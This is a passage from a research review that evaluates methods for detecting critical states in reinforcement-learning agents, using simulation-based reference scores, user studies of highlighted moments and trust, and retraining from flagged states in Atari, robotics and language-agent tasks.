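Work outside Atari games also suggests that quick-to-compute proxy scores are useful but unreliable. In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a robot-control model in a simulated kitchen. At each of 500 saved states, they sample several actions from the model. They estimate each action's chance of success by executing it and letting the model continue from there. Their reference score is the success rate of the best sampled action minus the average. The proxy, which requires no simulation, is how much the model's internal representations of the sampled actions vary. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.493,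 where 1 would mean that they put the states in the same order.

The reference score can be wrong, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Suppose that 32 actions all have a true success rate of 50%, so the choice doesn't matter. If a researcher estimates each rate from ten trials, the best action will appear to succeed about 82% of the time, and the state will get a score of about 0.32 instead of zero. Choosing the best action from one set of trials and estimating its success rate from another would remove this bias.

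A learned critic, a network that estimates Q-values, can be unreliable too. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), a study of ventilation in buildings, describes a critic that picked the best candidate action in only five of ten states. A later check of 30 states confirmed that it was unreliable. The researchers instead ran each candidate in the simulator. Because the simulator and controller were repeatable, one run per candidate gave its exact value.

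### Safety margins and the 47% result

Grushin and colleagues convert the proxy into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a tolerance ζ chosen by the user:

s(t, ζ) = the largest n for which c(t, n′) ≤ ζ for every n′ up to n

To estimate the margin quickly, they take each proxy value and each n and find the level that 95% of the measured true criticalities stay below. The margin is the largest n for which this level is within the tolerance. The results form a table that an agent can use while it runs. They built the levels from one part of the data and tested them on 200 other moments. Between 93% and 100% of the true criticalities stayed below the levels, depending on the game, the agent and n.

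The 95% applies to expected losses, not individual outcomes. A moment in Pong with a true criticality of 0.3 counts as safe if the tolerance is 0.5, even though random actions might lose a whole point 30% of the time.

A proxy with many false negatives also makes the margins less useful. If many low-scoring moments are critical, the 95% level rises, and safe moments with the same score also get a small margin.

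To test the margins, Grushin and colleagues recorded them shortly before the agent lost its ship in 100 episodes of Beamrider:

| Agent | Tolerance | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |

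The A3C agent's margin was already well below average four steps before the loss. The APE-X agent's margin was close to average at that point and did not clearly fall until the last two steps.

The lowest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of the A3C agent's losses and 22% of the APE-X agent's. If the margins carried no information, each figure would be about 5%. Grushin and colleagues conclude from the A3C result that supervising 5% of that agent's decisions could prevent roughly half of its errors.

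Both percentages describe the proxy value just before the loss. A step in an Atari game lasts a fraction of a second, so a human supervisor would have no time to react to a warning one step ahead. The result is better evidence that the margins can help an analyst find the right part of a recording than that they can help prevent the loss.

### Decisive mistakes can have low true criticality

True criticality compares random actions with the agent's own policy. If the policy is about to make a serious mistake, random actions are unlikely to do much worse and may do better. Suppose the agent is about to steer into a missile and lose 1 point of return, while its other five actions are safe. A random action loses only 1/6 of a point on average, so the true criticality is −1 + 1/6, or about −0.83. A safety margin computed directly from this value would classify the moment as safe for one random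 action, because −0.83 is below any sensible tolerance.

Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the agent's own actions lead to its destruction. They argue that the proxy is usually still high in these cases because the network has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. The 47% result supports this, but it also means the proxy was useful at moments where it disagreed with the reference answer. The test compares the proxy with actual losses in the game rather than with true criticality.

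Values are positive at moments where the agent's choice was better than chance and negative where it was worse. An analyst who wants to know why an agent lost should therefore look for large negative values as well as large positive ones.

### Choices that simulation doesn't settle

Simulation replaces a labeller's judgement with a measurement, but the researcher still has to decide what to measure. The number of random actions, n, can change which moments look important. More random actions don't always do more harm; in Pong, 16 random actions sometimes harmed the APE-X agent more than 32 did. A burst of random actions could leave the agent "confused" enough to lose a second point after it had regained control.

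The researcher also has to decide what counts as a mistake. A uniformly random action can be the one the agent would have chosen anyway, which reduces the measured effect. With n = 1, this happens in half of the trials if there are two actions, but in only one in 18 if there are 18. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Know your Trajectory*. At each state of a recorded run, they force the agent to take a different action from the one it chose and then let it continue. They use the results to check whether the whole run was good, but the same procedure could score individual steps.

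For robots, a random action may be far larger than any error the robot would really make. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, consider only small changes, δ, to an expert's action a:

C(s) = max Q̄(s, a + δ) − Q̄(s, a)

Here Q̄ is a learned score that is higher when an action is more likely to lead to failure, and the maximum covers all changes within a set limit. Ciftci and colleagues plot their score for a robot that picks up a hammer and drives in a nail. The score peaks just before the grasp, when the gripper is lining up with the handle and a small error can make the hammer fall. The variance of the Q-values and the gap between the best and average Q-value miss this phase and peak during contact.

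The example shows how much the choice of mistake can matter, but it is not a ground-truth test. The plot covers one demonstration, and the researchers identify alignment as the critical phase because that makes sense to them. Q̄ is also a network's estimate, learned from runs in which an adversary could disturb the robot at every step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single error. A direct test would be to shift the gripper slightly at different moments, leave the rest of the run undisturbed, and count the failures.

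True criticality also depends on the reward function. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* received a reward of zero when a ghost caught them, so they lost only the points they could have collected afterwards. An encounter with a ghost late in the game could therefore have a low true criticality even though a human player would consider it decisive. Discounting similarly lowers the true criticality of states where mistakes have distant consequences. Grushin and colleagues considered undiscounted rewards but decided against them because the agent learns to maximise discounted reward. Someone who cares about the final score may still prefer the undiscounted version.

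Finally, the answer holds for one policy. After further training, the researcher has to run the simulations again.

### Resampling the actions of a language-model agent

For language-model agents, Shen and colleagues obtain a reference answer by replacing the agent's action with others it might have taken. The method suits their search agents because most of an agent's state is the text it has produced and read, which is easy to save and reload. Their main tests use a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so a repeated search returns the same pages.

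Resampling the action had almost no effect on the outcome in over half of the 294 states, but in about 10% the final reward had a standard deviation above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, a standard deviation above 0.4 means that the agent succeeds with between 20% and 80% of its possible actions. The maximum, 0.5, means that it succeeds with half of them.

The states just before the agent searched or opened a page were more critical than those before it summarised a text or gave an answer. Early states also tended to matter more than later ones. But neither the type of action nor the position fully determined criticality, so a rule based on either would miss some critical states.

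In one example, two agents had to name the husband of the singer Rosanne Cash. Both found that she had married Rodney Crowell in 1979. One answered "Rodney Crowell", while the other searched again, learned that she had married John Leventhal in 1995, and answered correctly. Shen and colleagues identify the choice between answering and searching again as the critical one.

The method can't detect this kind of error if the agent never considers searching again, because every resampled action would produce the same wrong answer and the standard deviation would be zero. Entropy, which Shen and colleagues use as a proxy that takes less compute, would also be low. They acknowledge that training guided by entropy works less well when a model is confidently wrong. To find such errors, a researcher would have to supply an action the agent would not have chosen, as in the definition of a decisive error.

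Letting the agent finish without randomness isolates the effect of one action, but it tests only one continuation per action. Suppose an agent recovers from a bad search when it always takes its most likely action, but fails to recover in 40% of ordinary runs. The resampling test would show no effect. Averaging over several random continuations would reveal the effect but require more runs.

### Key-and-door tasks

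In a key-and-door task, part of the answer is known by design, because an agent that never picks up the key can't open the door. Researchers use such tasks to test credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* uses the exact advantages in a ten-cell corridor as a reference for its plot of critical states and to measure how many runs different methods need.

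The study compared RICL, in which a language model reads each run and gives advice, with the ordinary Monte Carlo method, which averages the returns of many runs. It measured each method's error as the KL divergence between the policy improved using the estimated advantages and the policy improved using the exact ones. RICL needed about ten runs to reach the error that Monte Carlo reached with about 1,000, and its results varied less across eight repetitions.

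This tests accuracy without relying on human labels. But the language model presumably had prior information that keys open doors, which the Monte Carlo method lacked. The advantage might shrink or disappear in a task where that information is misleading, for example if the key is useless and a lever at the other end of the corridor opens the door. Each RICL run also requires extra calls to a language model, so 100 times fewer runs doesn't mean 100 times less computation.

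The design of a task also doesn't determine which definition of a critical state is right. Suppose a light at the start of a T-shaped maze shows the agent whether to turn left or right for the reward when it reaches the junction. A test with random actions would identify the junction as critical if a wrong turn is final. It would give the step with the light a low score, because the agent sees the light whatever it does. A test that hid observations would identify the light as critical. A detector that looks for frames revealing the return might flag only the frame after the turn, when the agent's success or failure becomes visible. All three answers are correct under their own definitions, so a designer who knows everything about the maze still has to choose a definition.

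### Agents trained to use a planted cue

A researcher can also give the agent a habit and test whether an explanation method finds it. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus and colleagues, 2018) did this with "hint pixels" in Pong, Breakout and SpaceInvaders. An expert agent played each game, and the researchers encoded its most likely action as a pattern of pixels at the top of every frame. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. These agents could copy the expert's action from the hint without using the rest of the frame. Control agents received the same training with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself.

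After three million frames, all the agents played at or above the human baseline. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

The control agents make this a strong test. Their frames also contained hint pixels, so a method that merely highlighted anything bright or unusual would have highlighted those pixels for both kinds of agent. The maps must therefore have depended on what the agents had learned.

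The answer is not fully known, though. The training made the hint sufficient, but it didn't force the agents to ignore everything else. In some frames, the agents trained on real hints also attended to the ball, so a saliency map that highlighted both could be right. The researcher could find out how much the agent relied on each by scrambling the hint in some games, hiding the ball in others, and measuring the loss of reward.

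Greydanus and colleagues write that the result validates their method because it can find regions "that we already know to be important". The cue it finds is fixed in place, easy to separate from the rest of the picture, and enough by itself to determine the action. A method that missed such a cue would be hard to trust, but one that finds it may still fail in ordinary play, where an agent might combine several moving objects with its memory of earlier frames. In Pong, for example, the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle carry nearly the same information, so blurring one of them may hardly change the agent's choice even if the agent normally uses both.

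The paper uses the same kind of saliency map to claim that an ordinary Pong agent paid little attention to the ball and had overfitted to its opponent. In their survey, Atrey and colleagues list both claims as unsupported by experiments. The success with hint pixels makes the claims more credible but doesn't test them.

The hint-pixel test also concerns parts of a frame, not steps of an episode. To test a detector of critical steps, a researcher could show the hint at only a few randomly chosen moments and make the outcome depend on taking the right action at those moments. Control agents would see equally conspicuous pixels at moments when their actions made no difference. The researcher would know which moments were decisive, and a detector would pass if it flagged only those. If it flagged the hints in both cases, it would be responding to their appearance. Like a detector tested on planted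 errors in agent logs, it would still need a test on natural episodes, where critical moments are unmarked and several may contribute to the result.

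## Studies of whether people find the highlighted states useful

A reference answer from simulation can show whether a detector flags the right steps, but user studies are needed to test whether people benefit from seeing them. In some studies, participants say which highlights they prefer. In others, they do a task with a known answer, such as picking the better of two agents, and researchers measure whether the highlights help. A few studies examine trust, meaning whether people rely on the agent where it is competent and take over where it isn't. Preference, task performance and trust need to be measured separately because people often like explanations that don't help them.

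User studies are also fairly rare. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included user studies.

### Which highlights people prefer

Cheng and colleagues asked a convenience sample of 41 people to compare StateMask with three other detectors: one that flags high-value states, one that flags large Q-value gaps, and EDGE. Of the participants, 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it. Participants watched videos of the football game Kick-And-Defend with each method's critical steps highlighted, and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask got 71% of the votes when the agent was near-optimal and 59% when it was sub-optimal. Random choice would give each method about 25%, so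 the preference is clear even in a small sample.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask is better at helping users understand an agent's policy. However, their question measures plausibility, since participants didn't have to demonstrate any understanding and no answer could be wrong. If a kicker loses because of a clumsy run-up, a faithful detector should highlight the run-up, but viewers who expect the kick to decide the game would vote for a detector that highlights the kick. StateMask's lower share of votes for the sub-optimal agent fits this concern, although the difference is only about five people.

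In the action-replacement test on the same game, StateMask and the Q-value gap were nearly tied when 10% of the steps were replaced with random actions, yet the Q-value gap received at most 29% of the votes for the near-optimal agent. Viewers may have noticed a real difference that the test doesn't measure, or StateMask's highlights may just have looked better.

Guo and colleagues asked 30 people a similar question about EDGE and the saliency maps from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Twenty-one found EDGE more helpful for understanding why an agent had won or lost. The paper gives a p-value of 0.008, but that is the probability that 22 or more people would pick EDGE if they chose at random. The probability for 21 or more is 0.021. The preference is probably real, but the question favoured EDGE because saliency maps aren't designed to identify the moment that decided an episode.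 People might also have preferred a method that marked a few moments at random to the saliency maps.

### Picking the better agent

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) tested whether short videos of important moments help people judge an agent. Its algorithm runs 50 games, scores each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values, and makes a video of five clips, each with 40 consecutive states around an important one. The study used three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched videos of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice.

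In the first experiment, 40 people also saw videos made from the opening clips of the agent's play and videos made from random clips. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, someone who was right 60% of the time with random clips would be right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The random clips are the better control because the opening clips misled viewers, probably by showing the best agent taking risks that they mistook for poor play.

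HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than random clips only when people chose between the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the difference between the weakest and the strongest was obvious even from random clips. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than random clips for all three pairs.

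The second experiment also included HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version that avoids showing several similar states and therefore includes some with lower importance scores. In the hardest comparison, participants' odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the original algorithm, so the states with the highest scores did not make the most useful summary.

Guo and colleagues found no clear benefit from EDGE in a similar task. They showed people episodes of two runners in You-Shall-Not-Pass, one well trained and the other overfitted to a single opponent. Of the 15 people who saw EDGE's highlights, 11 identified the well-trained agent, compared with 10 of the 15 who saw saliency maps. The statistical test counted only people who answered correctly and found the explanation helpful, which left 7 in the EDGE group and 5 in the saliency-map group (p = 0.456).

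The study concludes that the two methods are about equally useful, but its sample is too small to support this. By the same test, even a difference of 14 correct answers to 10 would not have been significant at the 5% level. The study also had no group that watched the episodes without an explanation, so people might have done just as well without either method.

The saliency maps had already helped people with a similar judgement in Breakout. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, participants watched an overfitted agent that relied on hint pixels and a control agent, first without the maps and then with them. Without the maps, 67.7% thought the overfitted agent mainly used the ball. With them, the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels, and 58.1% judged the control agent's strategy to be more robust. This task suits feature-level explanations because the overfitted agent's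 fault was the cue it used, not its behaviour at a particular moment.

### Working out what an agent is trying to do

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* highlights what it calls strategic states. The method, SSX, groups states according to how the policy moves between them. From each group, it picks states, such as a doorway between two rooms, that lie on many of the policy's likely routes to other groups. A strategic state is therefore an intermediate goal, and a mistake there does not necessarily have serious consequences.

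The user study used two agents in a small version of Pac-Man, one trained to eat the food and the other to hunt the ghost. For each question, participants saw an explanation of one agent and identified its goal as "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". Each person answered ten questions with SSX and ten with Viper-D, which presents a decision tree as rules and pictures. The researchers removed five of the 37 responses as probable duplicates. In the remaining 32, participants were significantly more accurate with SSX (p = 0.01). They also rated it higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

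Part of SSX's advantage may come from the "Unclear" option, which participants chose for more than 25% of the Viper-D explanations and fewer than 5% of the SSX ones. If the researchers counted "Unclear" as wrong, participants forced to guess would have got about half of those answers right, which would have narrowed the gap by at least ten percentage points.

The two explanations also differ in format. SSX shows game boards and Viper-D shows rules, so the result doesn't establish that SSX chose the right states. Random boards in the same layout would have been a better control. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes such a control. Some participants see states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and others see randomly sampled ones, in each case with or without a breakdown of the rewards the agent expects.

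For a harder task, Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. They recruited 100 people online, showed them a game screen with an explanation, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions with each of four explanation methods and rated their confidence each time.

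None of the four methods flags critical states, so the results don't evaluate any detector in this report. They do show how far researchers can rely on participants' opinions:

| Method | What participants saw | Correct (%) | Correct when confident (%) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0 | 57 | 3.56 |
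| TRD Summarisation | The rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 37 | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7 | 28 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5 | 24 | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The column for confident answers combines "confident" and "very confident".

Only the videos led to better than random accuracy for every goal. Most of TRD Summarisation's advantage over guessing came from the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only agent that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy with TRD Summarisation averaged about 30%. SARFA did no better than guessing, although the pieces it marked as important in Puri and colleagues' chess puzzles had closely matched those chosen by expert players. A map of what matters for the next move may contain too little information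 about a long-term goal.

### Confidence, ratings and accuracy

Participants thought they understood the sentences naming the next action almost as well as the videos, but with the sentences they were right only about half as often. They gave TRD Summarisation the lowest ratings, though their accuracy with it was the second highest. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their ratings of how easy or understandable an explanation was.

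People's confidence in an answer was a useful guide to its accuracy only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Only five answers were "very unconfident", too few to draw a conclusion from. With the sentences, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. With SARFA, people were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies, including the one that combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, also found that people performed poorly but were highly confident.

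Summaries can also help people more than their confidence or ratings suggest. When Amir and Amir's participants compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did but no more confident. The researchers suspect that people who see a short summary don't realise what it leaves out. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped 20 people answer questions about how several agents coordinate their tasks. The participants rated it only slightly better than the baseline, even though they had been told their scores first.

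In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what an explanation enables people to do. They suggest asking participants to predict the agent's next action, its goal or its next subgoal, or to identify a change in the state that would alter its choice. For people who work alongside an agent, researchers could measure the team's score or how often its members get in each other's way. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a condition with no explanation, to identify tasks that people can do without one.

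Predicting an agent's next action may be easy, and knowing that action reveals little about behaviour over thousands of steps. Subgoals are more informative, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true subgoal, so researchers may have to annotate states by hand. The test would then again depend on human labels, with the same weaknesses as in the gridworld. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, partly because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike.

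### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues tested whether critical states help people judge when to trust an agent. In their Pong study, they divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups each saw a different hand-built set of critical states, and the sixth read only that the policy won 95% of its games. One set was correct, and each of the others contained an error, such as a missing critical state, an uncritical state presented as critical, or a wrong action in a critical state. Participants then said whether they would take control in each of six states, which they had judged as critical or not at the start of the study.

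People who saw the policy take wrong actions trusted it less, were less willing to deploy it, and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set did (p < 0.0001 for all three). Leaving critical states out of the set had no significant effect on these ratings and at most a weak effect on decisions to take control, so users of a detector may not notice the critical states it misses. Almost half of the people who had seen the policy act correctly in critical states would still have taken control in a similar state.

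The driving study used critical states from trained policies. Policy A crashed once every 700 steps on average and policy B once every 640, but B also failed in some simple traffic situations that A could handle. Of three groups of 20 people, one saw each policy in its ten selected critical states, one saw each in random states, and one saw each in a one-minute drive. All three groups then rated how likely they were to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical. As in the Pong study, they had already seen these situations at the start.

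Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured A, but not significantly, so an opinion survey alone might have missed the effect. But the measure of taking control also recorded only what participants said they would do, because they rated pictures and never had to intervene in a moving car.

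It is less certain that their trust was accurate in each situation. Huang and colleagues pooled the seven critical situations in their analysis, so the result shows that people were more wary of B overall, but not that they would take control where B fails and leave it alone elsewhere. People who saw critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, and some of this extra trust in B may have been misplaced.

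Some of B's critical states were visibly wrong because they were ordinary situations. These states were informative because they conflicted with people's expectations, like the empty crosswalk in Huang and colleagues' example of a hypothetical car.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had participants correct an agent's actions in a gridworld with coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, a program proposed the pre-trained policy that best matched their corrections, which could be better or worse than the old one. Some participants received only a notice of the update. Others saw both policies side by side on the same board, on a random board, or on the board where the policies' scores differed most. At the end, participants chose whether the agent or they themselves would play for a bonus.

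The boards where the two policies' scores differed most were the most helpful for judging whether an update had improved the agent, especially when it had made the agent worse. They also led to better-calibrated trust. Finding these boards required knowing how well both policies scored on each one. This is easy in a small gridworld with a known reward, but someone deciding whether to trust a self-driving car would rarely have that information.

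### Useful highlights and correct highlights

Good results in a user study are only indirect evidence that a detector flags the right states. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people could tell the weakest agent from the strongest about as well with random clips as with HIGHLIGHTS, so that task didn't require seeing critical states. Viewers can also like a wrong highlight if it shows a dramatic moment, such as a goal that was already certain.

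People may also perform poorly when the highlighted states are correct. For example, a detector might correctly flag the moment when Pac-Man turns away from a ghost, but a viewer who sees only that frame can't tell what happened next. Amir and Amir show 40 states around each important one because a single state may mean little without context.

*XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, warns that relying too heavily on human evaluation rewards persuasive explanations, because people favour simple ones. It therefore tests only fidelity and stability. This is a good objection to StateMask's preference survey, but it is much weaker against tasks with a known answer, where a persuasive but misleading explanation should lead people to choose the wrong agent or goal.

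User studies matter most when the explanation is meant for people. If a supervisor must decide when to take over from an agent, an explanation that doesn't improve those decisions has failed, even if its flagged steps do well in the action-replacement test. Fidelity still matters, because an unfaithful explanation could help people with the agents in one study and mislead them about the next. If a program uses the flagged states to retrain the agent, people don't need to find them helpful.

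One experiment could test usefulness and correctness together. Researchers would make clips of the same length around states chosen by the detector, by true criticality, by a simple rule such as "the ball is approaching", and at random. Participants would use the clips to choose between agents. If the detector's clips helped no more than random ones, its scores would not be useful for that task, even if they were accurate. If clips chosen by true criticality helped more than the detector's, the detector's errors would probably be making its clips less helpful.

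None of these studies measures whether highlights help an analyst find out why an agent lost, which is perhaps the most obvious use for a detector. Guo and colleagues asked participants which explanation was better for this purpose, but didn't ask them why the agent lost. A researcher could ask participants to name the step where the agent went wrong and the action it should have taken, then replay the episode with that correction to see whether the agent wins.

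## Using flagged states to improve the agent

Researchers can also test a detector by training the agent on the states it flags. Suppose 10 of the 200 steps in an episode decide the result. An agent that always practises from the start spends 5% of its practice on those steps. If the program resets the simulator to just before them, the agent reaches them far more often. Training on those steps should therefore raise the return more than training on others. If training on flagged states raises the return more than training on other states, that would be evidence that the detector has found the steps that matter.

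This argument has two weaknesses. The agent may improve for reasons unrelated to the flagged states, such as extra training, more exploration, better settings or a wider variety of starting positions. A correct detector may also bring no gain because the agent has nothing left to learn. A state where only one of four actions succeeds is critical by the gap between the best and average Q-values. But the most that training can gain there is

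max Q(s, a) − Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

which is zero if the agent already picks the best action every time.

### Patching in EDGE and StateMask

Guo and colleagues used the steps flagged by EDGE to build a look-up table that corrects an agent's policy. Their program replays a lost episode up to the flagged steps and tries random actions there until it finds a way to win. It then stores the winning actions in the table with the states where they apply. In Pong, this raised the win rate by 2.75 points, while using the steps flagged by some rival detectors lowered it.

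Cheng and colleagues repeated this kind of patching in two games. In Kick-And-Defend, no detector produced a gain. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the gain was 0.75 points with the detector that flags high-value states, 0.25 with StateMask and zero with EDGE. StateMask had done much better than the high-value detector when the researchers replaced 10% of the agent's actions in this game, so the detectors rank differently on the two tests. However, the patching gains amount to only a few games in 500.

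StateMask replaces the table with retraining. The program replays an episode up to the start of the flagged steps, and the agent continues learning from there to the end of the game. The results table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points.

| Game | EDGE | Highest value | Largest Q-value gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.13 | +0.53 | +1.47 | +1.87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +0.07 | +1.07 | +0.12 | +2.42 |
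| Kick-And-Defend | +1.03 | +0.70 | +0.97 | +1.37 |
| Connect 4 | +2.00 | +1.47 | +1.33 | +2.40 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | +0.03 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +2.47 |
| DouDizhu | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.47 |

StateMask comes first in every game, but the comparison includes neither random states nor ordinary further training. Retraining at any point in the game might have produced some of the +1.87 gain in Pong.

The published spreads also look too small. The standard deviation for Pong is 0.12 points, which is what three repeats of 500 games give if two agree and the third differs by one game. For an agent that wins 90% of the time, independent sets of 500 games would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The repeats therefore probably shared their starting conditions, which makes the spread a poor measure of how much luck affected the retraining. StateMask's lead over the Q-value gap in Pong is 0.40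 points, or two games in 500.

Cheng and colleagues left out three games because the agents were already nearly optimal and retraining could improve them very little. One was Breakthrough, where StateMask had its clearest lead in the action-replacement test.

### Restarting from flagged states in RICE

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) improves this retraining and compares it with random restarts. Before each round of training, with a set probability, usually 25% or 50%, the program runs the original agent for an episode and starts training from the most critical state in that episode. Otherwise it starts from the normal beginning. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, measured by how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed network.

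In the control, the program restarts from a randomly chosen state of the episode, and the rest of the procedure is the same. The table gives the final reward, with standard deviations in brackets. For the malware task, it gives the percentage of altered programs that escape detection.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Random restarts | Flagged restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 (39) | 3,664 (21) |
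| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 (6) | 3,983 (3) |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 (0.42) | −2.66 (0.03) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 (1) | 2,139 (3) |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 (0.28) | 16.56 (0.63) |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 (2.34) | −20.02 (0.32) |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 (1.77) | 17.03 (1.65) |
| Malware | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 (7.6) | 57.5 (8.7) |

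In the top four tasks, all simulated robots, random restarts achieve 86% to 94% of the improvement that flagged states bring. The remaining difference in Hopper is well within the spread. The flagged states matter more in the other tasks. In mining, network defence and driving, their advantage over random restarts is more than twice the combined spread, and random restarts leave the network-defence agent worse than before. Flagged states also do better in the malware task, but the spread is too large to be sure.

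This is good evidence that the flagged states are useful in some tasks, although the sample budgets may not have been equal. Training the detector took 300,000 samples in Hopper and 10 million in network defence, and random restarts don't need a detector. Cheng and colleagues also varied the restart probability and exploration bonus by task. If they chose these values to suit the flagged version, the control was at a slight disadvantage.

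Restarting only from flagged states, as in the older StateMask procedure, made the network-defence and driving agents worse than before retraining. A case study of the malware task suggests why. After such training, the agent succeeded in 50.8% of tests that began at flagged states but only 36.2% of those that began normally, compared with 33.8% for the original agent. Mixing in normal starts during training raised the success rate from normal starts to 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%. None of these versions restarted from random states, so the case study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using flagged states rather than from varying the starting points.

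RICE's detector is a simplified StateMask that maximises the agent's reward instead of preserving it. The earlier variant with this objective treated decisive mistakes as unimportant, although retraining can help most by correcting them. In these eight tasks, however, restarts chosen by the original StateMask worked almost as well as RICE's.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that restarting from a critical state helps little if the agent has already found the best action there, as it may have. They suggest filtering the flagged states by whether the policy has settled. A very weak agent can leave the detector with no useful states to choose from. This happened in Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The original agent rarely left the starting area, and RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone.

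The biggest improvement in the malware task came from people examining the scores. When the agent repeated an action several times in a row, the detector scored only the first as important, although the task rewarded each one similarly. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the reward function. Training an agent with a corrected and rescaled reward raised the success rate from 42.2% to 72.0%, compared with 57.5% for restarts from flagged states. A careful reading of the reward function might have revealed the same flaw without the scores.

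### The Seaquest result

Liu and colleagues used the Deep State Identifier to change how an agent learns instead of where it starts. Their agent is a DQN, a network that learns Q-values. In the multi-step version, it learns from the next n rewards plus its own estimate of what follows:

target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

With a larger n, a reward affects the value estimates of earlier actions sooner, but those estimates also depend on more of the later actions. Liu and colleagues set n for each state to the number of steps until the most critical of the next five states. The rows below give the return in Seaquest after 5 million steps of training, unless stated otherwise.

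| How the lookahead n was chosen | Return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 1,473 | 407 |
| Always 5 | 1,987 | 116 |
| At random from 1 to 5 | 3,250 | 638 |
| By grid search | 3,937 | 459 |
| By the detector, at most 5 | 4,147 | 378 |
| Standard DQN, 25 million steps | 3,525 | 64 |

The paper emphasises the rise from 1,987 to 4,147. But choosing n at random achieves 58% of that rise, and a grid search achieves 90%, because always looking five steps ahead was a poor setting for this game.

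The random lookahead comes closest to isolating the effect of the flagged states, because it also varies n but does so without using the detector's output. The detector's advantage over it is 897 points, compared with a combined spread of about 740. The detector's advantage over the grid search is 211 points, which could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary, which seems right.

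Even the random lookahead is an imperfect control. If the detector mostly chose two or three steps, it might have done well because those lengths work well regardless of the state. A stricter control would shuffle the detector's choices of n among the states, keeping the same values but removing their connection to the flagged states.

The figure of 5 million steps also excludes the detector's training data, which for Seaquest is 8,000 episodes, or about 21 million frames. A grid search adds computation that is easy to overlook, because it needs a training run for every value it tries.

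### Weighting demonstrations with SCRIM

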